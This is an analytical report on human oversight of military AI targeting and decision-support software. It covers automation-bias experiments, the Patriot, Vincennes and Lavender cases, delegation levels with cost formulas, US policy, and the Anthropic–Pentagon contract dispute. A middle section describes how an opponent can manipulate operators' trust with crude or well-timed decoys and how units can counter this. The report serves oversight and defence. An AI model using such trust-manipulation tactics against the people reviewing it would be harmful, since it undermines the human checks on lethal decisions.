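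Whether human review improved accuracy depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, people working alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, review adds least where people are weaker than the AI, which is where an agency has the strongest reason to use software.

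There are fewer military experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and gave an initial answer. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a little more and dropped to 16% among those with the most.

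Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But switching isn't always a mistake. On average, participants correctly identified only 53% of the aircraft during practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where everyone could see enough to check it, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

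Neither figure is the m in the formula, because m also includes cases where a cadet misidentified the aircraft unaided and then got the same wrong answer from the AI. The experiment doesn't count those cases as automation bias. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right. If they did as well in the timed rounds, about 23% of the wrong advice matched their own mistake. Adding the 8% of wrong advice that changed their minds gives a miss rate of about 31%.

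The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. Those figures look too high. Only about half the rounds contained correct advice, so cadets would have had to misidentify nearly all the aircraft in those rounds themselves and then reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

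The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, used a replica of a real targeting system's interface in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that soldiers approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from the software. The gap was widest for strikes likely to cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

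That is good evidence of which source soldiers prefer, but weaker evidence of whether they catch errors, because a force can approve fewer of the strikes its software recommends than of those its analysts recommend and still approve too many.

In an Australian study, software labels made no measurable difference to trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainees 12 short clips each of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The trainees controlled a simulated gun. Some clips carried correct labels in the style of vision software, some carried wrong ones, and some had none. In one set of clips, trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, a mistake that a correct label might have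 prevented. With only 81 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. The trainees had also heard beforehand that the labels might be wrong.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion. In two experiments, people trusted a robot's advice too much when they had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

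### Why the results conflict

The findings differ partly because some reviewers could see more than others. The Australian trainees watched about 20 seconds of video and could judge for themselves, so they ignored the labels. Holbrook's participants were unsure what they had seen and relied on the advice. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also switched slightly more often in the harder rounds. An analyst looking at a clear picture of a truck can judge it much as the trainees did, but an officer looking at a score based on a thousand intercepted phone calls has much less to judge by.

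The stakes also matter, but their effect varies. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025), a review of how people behave when an adversary attacks their AI, cites some studies in which high risk made people more cautious about AI and others in which it made them keener to use it. In *Black Box Warfare*, rejecting the software meant not launching a strike, so distrust of the software and reluctance to kill bystanders favored the same choice. But when a missile is approaching a ship, the cautious choice may be to fire.

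Time has a more consistent effect. Fan and colleagues report that people tend to follow AI under tight deadlines. They also report that having longer to decide improves accuracy and makes people more willing to accept the AI's advice.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. Horowitz and Kahn measured switching, the Israeli study approval, and the Australian study correct decisions. A systematic review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found under-reliance more common than over-reliance across many settings, but an average like that is weak evidence about a particular unit.

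None of these experiments closely resembles months of targeting work in a war. Participants made about a dozen decisions, knew that nobody would die, and in the aircraft experiments received wrong advice about half the time. A targeting officer might see one error in 50 recommendations, late in a shift, after weeks in which the software was nearly always right. Participants in the Israeli study may also have behaved differently because they were being watched, as a reader commented on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). These differences mostly suggest that automation bias is worse in the field than in the laboratory, though how much worse is unknown.

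### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two opposite failures in American air defence because the systems involved are so alike. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track and classify aircraft and missiles, and both can fire with or without a person's approval.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defense system misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and crews had learned to trust the system after its success in the 1991 Gulf War. The default made sense against ballistic missiles, which leave crews very little time. But in at least one of the incidents, Patriot wasn't in fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong classification.

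The Navy preferred human decisions. It assigned several qualified sailors to identify each contact, and they could do so by hand even when Aegis was running automatically. Human control didn't prevent the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down an airliner in July 1988, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis showed the plane climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* a year earlier.

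Telling crews to doubt the software might have saved the aircraft in 2003 but wouldn't have helped the *Vincennes*, and telling them to trust it would have had the opposite effect. A specific check would have been more useful in both cases. On the *Vincennes*, a sailor could have read the altitude aloud twice, a few seconds apart, to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. A Patriot crew could have asked whether any friendly aircraft was due on that route. Such checks don't depend on how much the crew trusts the software, and they make it harder for the crew to see only what it expects.

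### How long did Israeli officers look?

The best-known dispute over human review concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that flagged suspected fighters in Gaza. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) traces it to April 2024 reports in +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to a passage of *Black Box Warfare* quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and operators reportedly approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

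Others dispute this picture. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, say early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders chose to accept. An article in JUSTICE, a legal magazine, says the army's standing procedures require a series of steps to confirm that a target is military. Another passage in JUSTICE says only a commander can decide to use force, but it also lists automation bias as a challenge.

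Both sides could be partly right. An officer might spend 20 seconds deciding whether a name belongs on a list, while other people spend much longer planning the strike. That would still be a problem if the planners took the name for granted, as several specialists did with the old database entry for the school in Minab. Strict written procedures also don't show how long anyone spent reviewing a name.

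The scale makes short reviews plausible. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, 50 officers would need about 46 such days. Approval logs would settle much of the dispute, particularly if they showed how often officers rejected a name and what evidence they opened before deciding. An officer who takes 20 seconds and rejects one name in five may be a better check on errors than one who takes ten minutes and rejects none.

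If Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders accepted a known level of confidence, that decision determined most of the errors before any officer saw a name. For illustration, if one in ten of the 37,000 names was wrong at that level, reviewers who caught half of the errors would still miss 1,850. Arguing about how many seconds officers spent on each name can therefore distract from the choice of confidence threshold.

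### Attacks on operators' trust

An opponent can also attack the reviewer's trust in the system. Fan and colleagues report that people often hesitate to use an AI system again after seeing a few conspicuous errors. This hesitation hinders an attacker who wants reviewers to accept the system's errors, but helps one who wants the system switched off.

Suppose analysts miss five army trucks in 100 with the software's labels and 30 without them. The opponent puts out crude decoys that the software flags but any analyst can see are fake. Each false alert wastes only a few seconds, but after a week of them the analysts turn the labels off. They then miss six times as many trucks, although the software never failed on a real one.

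An opponent can do the reverse by leaving the system alone until analysts stop checking it, then using one very good decoy. Fan and colleagues simulated attacks on a person who trusts software more after each success and less after each failure. More attacks weren't always more effective, and timing mattered a great deal. The simulated person follows a formula, so the study shows what to test on real analysts but doesn't measure how they behave. Few researchers are running those tests. Among 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025, the team found only nine that dealt seriously with the people using the systems.

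Units can make the first attack harder by counting errors on obvious decoys separately from errors on real vehicles. If the software is still finding the trucks, analysts have a reason to tolerate the decoy alerts, or to mute alerts for one stretch of road instead of everywhere. The second attack is harder to spot because nothing looks wrong until the good decoy arrives. Thoroughly checking a fixed share of recommendations, however well the software has been doing, at least keeps the opponent from knowing when nobody is checking. Busy periods need the same checks, because people under time pressure are more likely to accept whatever the software recommends.

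### Designing the review

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice has the best direct support of the common remedies. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites experiments in which asking people for their own decision first reduced over-reliance. In the aircraft experiments, everyone already gave an answer before the advice appeared, so a unit that shows analysts the label along with the picture may well have a higher rate of automation bias than the cadets' 8%.

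Analysts can't watch every hour of footage before the software flags something, but a unit can show them flagged clips with the labels hidden, mixed with some unflagged clips. The unflagged clips also reveal a few of the trucks the software missed. The drawback is that people get attached to their first answer. A crew that has already decided an aircraft is hostile, as on the USS *Vincennes*, may become harder to correct, so the procedure should require a second look whenever the person and the software disagree.

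**Planted errors.** A supervisor can slip deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue and see who accepts them. The evidence that this helps reviewers catch errors is indirect. Planting errors makes them more common, which matters if people become careless with software that is nearly always right, and it gives reviewers feedback that real cases often can't. It is also the simplest way to measure the miss rate, m. By the sample-size formula in the section on bias, about 140 planted errors are enough to measure a 10% miss rate to within five percentage points. At ten a day among 1,000 recommendations, that takes two weeks.

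The planted errors should include convincing decoys, because a miss rate measured on blurry photographs is weak evidence of how often reviewers would miss deception. The software must withdraw each planted error before anyone can act on it. If reviewers see too many, they may start to distrust sound recommendations, so the unit also has to track how often they reject correct ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. When people saw explanations but got no feedback on whether answers were right, teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. When people got both, teams did about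 0.3 standard deviations better than that benchmark, though this estimate is uncertain and rests on only 24 results. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

The pattern makes sense because an explanation can persuade reviewers whether or not the recommendation is right. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites a study of disinformation in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. Extra detail removed the Israeli soldiers' reluctance to rely on the software, which helps if the recommended strikes are sound and hurts if they aren't. A useful explanation would therefore show the reviewer something to check, such as the date of the last image or the intercepted message itself.

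**Minimum review time.** Research on deadlines supports giving reviewers more time, which is different from forcing them to wait. An officer with a two-minute timer can look at the screen for 20 seconds and at a phone for the rest. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations at 20 seconds each takes one analyst less than a working day, while two minutes each takes more than four days. Without extra analysts, a minimum time only creates a queue and pressure to drop the rule. Limiting how many recommendations each person receives is probably better, because it gives them time without dictating how to spend it.

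The West Point results are encouraging for training, but the cadets differed from the public in more than their training. They volunteered for the study, they were mostly men, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference. Short courses may also carry a risk, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI followed its advice most readily. That study measured general familiarity with AI, so a good short course on one system might not have the same effect. A unit can find out by testing operators on planted errors before and after the course.

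The content of training also matters. Patriot crews were well drilled, but their drills taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Training in when to disagree with the software, using cases where the software is wrong and cases where the operator's first impression is wrong, would prepare crews for both kinds of failure.

Campagner and colleagues found that a team of people and software could outperform both its members, even when the people showed some automation bias, if the people and the software tended to make different errors. An analyst who sees only the software's cropped picture of the truck is likely to share its mistakes. One who also sees a heat image, or a record of where the truck spent the night, has a better chance of catching them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest letting the AI do only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. Only three of their experiments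 had tried this, and the average gain was too uncertain to rule out chance. The software could search the footage and measure the truck, while the analyst works out what the truck is doing there.

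## Choosing how much to delegate

Somebody decides whether a person will review a recommendation long before an analyst sees it, usually by writing a rule or changing a software setting. A setting suitable for an office laptop that may have a virus is wrong for a building where people may be asleep.

### Levels of delegation

An agency has roughly four options, which differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

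| Level | What the software does | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System informs | Presents evidence without proposing an action | Works out what to do | Nothing happens |
| Human approves | Proposes an action and waits | Accepts or rejects it | Nothing happens |
| Human can veto | Announces an action and goes ahead unless stopped | Watches and intervenes | The software acts |
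| System acts | Acts at once | Sets the limits beforehand | The software acts |

Military writers call the second level "human in the loop", the third "human on the loop" and the fourth "human out of the loop". A 2026 paper by ARI, a Washington advocacy group on AI policy, follows the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz in arguing that the time between a system's failure and a person's correction matters most. Suppose software acts every ten seconds and a fault makes every action wrong. If a supervisor needs five minutes to notice, the software will have taken 30 wrong actions, whereas a person who had to approve each action would have a chance to stop the first.

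The biggest step in delegation is from requiring staff approval to giving staff only a veto. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and staff have time to review 600. If staff must approve each one, the other 400 join a visible backlog. If staff can only veto, those 400 take effect without review, and at a 1% error rate about four of them are wrong.

Crews can also lose track of which level they are on. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In the next incident, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare, and the change set off an automatic engagement without anyone deciding to fire. According to the account ARI cites, the director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

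### Three decisions compared

Six factors do most of the work in choosing a level, and they point in different directions for three common security decisions.

| Factor | Isolating an office computer | Close-in missile defence | Striking a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action | Some lost work | Possibly a friendly aircraft | Possibly many civilian deaths |
| Reversible? | Yes | No | No |
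| Time available | Minutes | Seconds | Usually hours or days |
| Exposure to attack | High | Moderate | High |
| Quality of review | Good, since logs show what happened | Poor, since there is no time | Good only with separate evidence |
| Conditions of use | Narrow | Narrow | Broad |
| Suitable level | System acts, staff check afterwards | System acts within limits the crew sets | System informs, or a human approves |

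When security software sees a laptop contacting a known criminal server, it can cut the laptop off from the network. If it is wrong, someone loses an hour's work and a technician reconnects the machine. If an analyst has to approve first, an intruder may spread to other machines while the alert sits unread. The software should therefore act first. But an intruder who learns the rule can make healthy computers look infected, so that the software shuts down the office. Limiting the software to ten automatic disconnections an hour would cap that damage. It should also need approval before disconnecting servers that a hospital or an airport depends on, because cutting them off is harmful and slow to reverse.

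Missile defence allows much less time. The Phalanx gun, which protects US Navy ships, can select and fire at a target without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second and the gun can hit it only in its last 1.5 kilometres. The gun then has five seconds, and a person who took that long to approve would leave no time to fire. People still make important decisions, but earlier, when they choose when to switch the gun to automatic, which part of the sky it covers, and what speed and heading count as a threat. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence publication, notes that automated air defences complete engagements on their own only within narrow limits that a human set in advance. Narrow conditions also make the system easier to test. The crew has to keep them narrow, for instance by keeping friendly aircraft out of the gun's sector.

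A building doesn't move, so another hour of checking usually does little harm. Many innocent things can make it look military, and an opponent can plant reports about it. Even a correct identification doesn't settle whether to strike. In British targeting, according to the same article, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with the law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen. In the article's hypothetical example, an enemy commander is in a compound beside an important cultural site. He is negotiating a ceasefire and is about to leave for an unknown destination.

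Delay suddenly becomes harmful in that case, but staff can decide days earlier whether killing him would be worth the collapse of the talks, so they don't need to delegate that judgment. Only the identification is left for the last few minutes, and software can help with that.

### What each option costs

A small calculation shows how these factors interact. Suppose an error costs 1,000 units, the software is wrong 1% of the time, and reviewers miss 30% of its errors. Each review costs 4 in delay. A person working alone from separate sources is wrong 3% of the time and costs 6 in delay. The average costs per case are:

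automatic action: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

software with review: 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 + 4 = 7

person alone: 0.03 × 1,000 + 6 = 36

Now suppose an opponent tampers with the inputs, so that the software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers miss half of its errors.

| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | 10 | 100 |
| Software with review | 7 | 54 |
| Person alone | 36 | 36 |

Having a person work alone goes from the worst option to the best, because the attack doesn't reach the separate sources. If it did and raised that person's error rate above 4.8%, review would again be better.

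Most agencies face a mixture of attacked and ordinary cases. If q is the share of cases under attack, automatic action costs 10 + 90q on average and review costs 7 + 47q. Review is cheaper than automatic action whatever q is. It stops paying when it costs as much as the person alone:

7 + 47q = 36, so q = 29/47, or about 62%

An urgent decision changes the result. Suppose a review costs 20 in delay instead of 4, and the person alone slows things down in proportion, at a cost of 30. Without an attack, review costs 23 and automatic action still costs 10, so review loses. In general, review beats automatic action only when the errors it catches are worth more than the delay:

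e × (1 − m) × C > D

Here e is the software's error rate, m the share of errors reviewers miss, C the cost of an error and D the cost of the delay. In this example, review avoids an average of 7 in error costs per case in ordinary conditions and 50 under attack. If the delay costs 20, automatic action has the lowest cost when fewer than about 30% of cases are under attack, review has the lowest cost between 30% and about 79%, and a person deciding alone has the lowest cost above that.

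Nobody knows q, but one way to choose without it is to compare how much more each option could lose than the best choice. At the lower delay cost, automatic action can lose up to 64 more than the best option, the person alone up to 29 more, and review up to 18 more. At the higher delay cost, the figures are 40 for automatic action, 50 for the person alone and 13 for review. Review has the smallest worst-case extra loss in both cases, which is a decent reason to choose it when the chance of attack is unknown.

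How much an agency delegates also affects q. The agency loses 90 from each successful attack if its software acts alone, 47 if people review the output, and nothing if a person works from separate sources. Opponents have more reason to attack once the agency automates, so the attack rate it measured while people were reviewing is probably lower than the rate it will face afterward.

The calculation also overstates the benefit of review because it leaves out the good recommendations that reviewers reject. If a wrongly rejected recommendation costs as much as a wrong action, rejecting just three good ones in a thousand cancels review's advantage over automatic action in ordinary conditions. If a rejection only leads to a second look that costs 50, reviewers can reject 5% of good recommendations and review still does slightly better than automatic action.

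### The case for delegating more

The argument for speed has reached official US doctrine. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the guidance describes present practice as "human in the loop" and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then be able to veto an action instead of having to approve it first. The guidance adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

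The same guidance warns against over-reliance on AI and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement and the guidance can both be true, because the official was describing the present and the guidance describes the future.

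In a memo signed on 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That is sound, and the risk of delay corresponds to the D in the formula. The memo also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. If approvals need no explanation, officials have a reason to approve requests that is unrelated to their merits.

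In ARI's view, jamming provides the strongest argument for autonomy, because a drone that needs a person's approval is useless once an opponent cuts its radio link. But ARI also points out that nobody can stop a mistake once the link is cut. An army that jams the link is likely to be using decoys too, so waiting becomes more harmful just as an attack on the drone's inputs becomes more likely. A sensible compromise is to let a drone that has lost contact finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen, but not pick a new one. Wood and colleagues treat this "last mile targeting" separately from control of a whole engagement, and it deserves separate rules.

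Supporters of delegation add that people make mistakes too, and argue that software should only have to perform better than they do. The War on the Rocks article goes further and argues that AI could improve oversight as well as speed. One model might act as a permanent red team, testing each proposed target against legal and strategic criteria. The article concludes that governments will almost certainly have to trust the technology more than they would now like. It also acknowledges that software can determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning the software's reasoning may use up the time it saves. The red-team model may also share the blind spots of the model it checks, particularly if both use the same database.

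The article's figure of about 86 seconds per decision overstates the time pressure because it assumes that one team handles every target in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour per target. Adding staff would therefore remove some of the apparent need for automation.

### The case for a human approver

Ramos, whose Rangers fired on the wrong location in Afghanistan, wants a person to make every lethal decision in close ground combat. He gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that software compares patterns of pixels, while a soldier considers intent and context. But he would have welcomed software that flagged contradictions in his information during that firefight, a use that fits the "system informs" level.

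He was the human in the loop and still made a mistake, which is the obvious objection. But he also recalls telling his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Whether or not approval reduces errors, an approver gives investigators and victims someone who can answer for the decision. If the approver had no real chance to refuse, that benefit disappears and the organisation only has someone to blame.

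ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group bases the number on research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic grasp of a situation and gain little after about seven.

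Part of that research comes from a laboratory study of drivers taking over from automated cars. A driver can recognise a lorry at a glance, but an officer can't tell in five seconds whether a database entry is seven years out of date. The five-second rule wouldn't have changed the outcome at Minab, and it requires less time than the 20 seconds that Lavender's operators reportedly spent on each name. It might not have saved the Tornado either. A nine-second engagement would satisfy the proposed law, but ARI reports that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds and argues that at such speeds the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless.

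ARI concedes that five seconds is a bare minimum and that operators also need training and a display that shows why the software made its recommendation. The proposal may be more useful for its legal effect, which is to make human approval the default and require anyone who wants to remove the person to justify doing so. A minimum that varied with the decision would fit the problem better, perhaps with none for missile defence and hours for a strike on a fixed building, but it would be harder to write into law.

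Some critics of requiring human approval do not want more automation. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, argues that people who call for a human in the loop probably have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted his computers in 1983. The people who nearly boarded the Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's mistake were also humans in the loop. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses also warned Congress in September that human approval might not be enough.

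These criticisms justify giving approvers separate evidence, but they are weak reasons to drop approval. In the cost comparison, reviewers who miss half the errors still cut the cost of an attack from 100 to 54. Approval adds nothing when approvers see only the software's display and it contains no trace of the error.

### The case for banning some delegations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he has called "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". This moral objection would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Those who disagree reply that a family saved by a more accurate weapon has benefited, whatever anyone thinks of the machine. Comparing harms can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what counts as a harm.

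Critics of a general ban also point out that it would be hard to define. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons can already act autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires a person's approval. If a software setting is the only difference, an inspector could hardly tell a banned weapon from a permitted one. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would also cover ship defences that navies have used for decades. The War on the Rocks article adds that governments can ban a physical weapon far more easily than a judgement hidden in a process. Rules about particular conditions, such as no automatic attacks on people in towns, look more workable than rules about "autonomy" in general. Wood and colleagues partly support this, arguing that a system's design rarely shows whether a use is acceptable,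 and that context and limits on use usually matter more.

The most widely supported ban on delegating decisions to AI covers nuclear launches. In a 2024 joint statement, the United States and China agreed that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. An error could kill millions, and no realistic saving in time would justify that risk. The statement does not provide for inspections, so each country has to trust the other to comply.

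A draft of the annual US defence bill would turn the American half of that commitment into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June to prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee didn't adopt a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

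A launch ban covers only the last step. The danger in 1983 came from the warning system, and a leader with ten minutes to decide would depend heavily on the software's output. Requiring a person to order the launch does little good if the same flaw has affected everything that person sees, so the warning needs a second, separate source, just as the truck on the road does.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

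The main American rule on delegation is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original 2012 version that January. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Designers must ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

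Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that there is no requirement for a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often describe this as one. "Appropriate" has no clear definition, so the same words can permit an automatic gun only on a ship, or in a city as well.

The directive takes practical effect through its reviews. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that covered programmes need one senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive either review when there is urgent military need, and laboratory work and early experiments fall outside the policy. Congress has shown interest in the waivers. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a provision on waiver notification.

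Software that recommends targets is hard to classify under these definitions. If an officer approves 50 proposed targets in a minute, a person has selected each one, so the process formally counts as semi-autonomous at most. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects sensors to strikes as a weapon system itself. That would bring far more programmes under review and require reviewers to examine both the missile and how officers use the recommendations. But a broad definition could also cover ordinary mapping and scheduling tools, and the Pentagon already has too few people to test its current systems.

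In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published revision, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. Trump told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to fast deployment, but also to ensure that AI is reliable, robust and controllable. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That definition doesn't require human approval, since a veto or even an undo button would satisfy it. The office of Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

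The Senate committee's draft bill would be more specific than the current directive. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and switch to manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's test office would test the system against opponents who adapt, but the Pentagon cut that office's proposed budget by two-thirds in this year's request. The House version leaves far more to the Pentagon, and over the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

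Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to field these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered staff to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Two months later, an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If revising the directive takes much longer, the command may settle its working habits before the revised rules are in place.

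### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth called for adopting AI at "wartime speed". On 9 January, he also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang notes that the order implied the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. The order soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude model was running inside the Maven platform.

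Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. NDTV reports that the company considered the technology not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and held that humans should make the final decision to use force. The objection about reliability could change as models improve, while the requirement for human decisions sounds more like a principle.

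The government's argument was about control. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though the agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

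On surveillance, the memorandum forbids activities that are "unauthorized or unlawful", so the two sides were arguing mostly about uses that the law might allow but Anthropic didn't want to support.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security danger, and the company challenged the designation in court. So far, a federal court in California has sided with Anthropic on the ground that the government had retaliated against the company, while a federal appeals court has left the designation in place. Neither ruling settles whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets.

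A commander can't plan around software that the supplier might switch off in the middle of a battle. A limit written into the contract beforehand doesn't create this problem, because the commander knows from the start what the system won't do and can arrange something else. Such a limit is no stranger than a manufacturer's refusal to certify an aircraft engine above a certain temperature.

A single company's refusal is still a weak safeguard, since the Pentagon can buy another model. "Any lawful use" is also a looser limit than it may seem, because the law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person's approval. The department that wants to use the software also writes the directive and can waive its reviews. Unless Congress passes something like the Senate committee's rules, the officials who choose how much to delegate will also judge whether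 they have delegated too much.

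## Monitoring in use and withdrawing trust

Those officials need a record of how the software has performed since it went into use to judge whether they have delegated too much. Testing before use covers one version of a model on cases the testers chose, and both the model and the opponent change afterwards.

### What to record

For each recommendation, a unit should keep enough for a stranger to reconstruct it a year later.

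| Record | What to keep | Why someone will need it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The video frames, the database entries and their dates, or the question and documents a language model received | To tell a bad model from a bad file |
| Model version and settings | The version number and the threshold in force that day | To avoid crediting a new version with an old one's record |
| Output and confidence | The exact label or text, and the score on the screen | To check calibration |
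| Reviewer's decision | Accept or reject, the time taken and the evidence opened | To measure how many errors reviewers miss |
| Outcome | What the vehicle turned out to be, who established it and when | To count errors |

It is essential to save a language model's answer itself, because the model can answer the same question differently another time. An investigator who repeats the question after an incident may get a correct answer and learn nothing about the wrong one.

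The records also have to fit together. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists logging across scattered infrastructure as an unsolved problem. For example, a drone unit may have the video, a supplier may have the model, and another office may have the target file. If all three used the same case number for each recommendation, that would solve much of the problem.

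Logs can contain personal data, and an enemy could use a log of a classifier's mistakes to learn which trucks get through, so only a few people should have access to a full log.

### Getting the right answers

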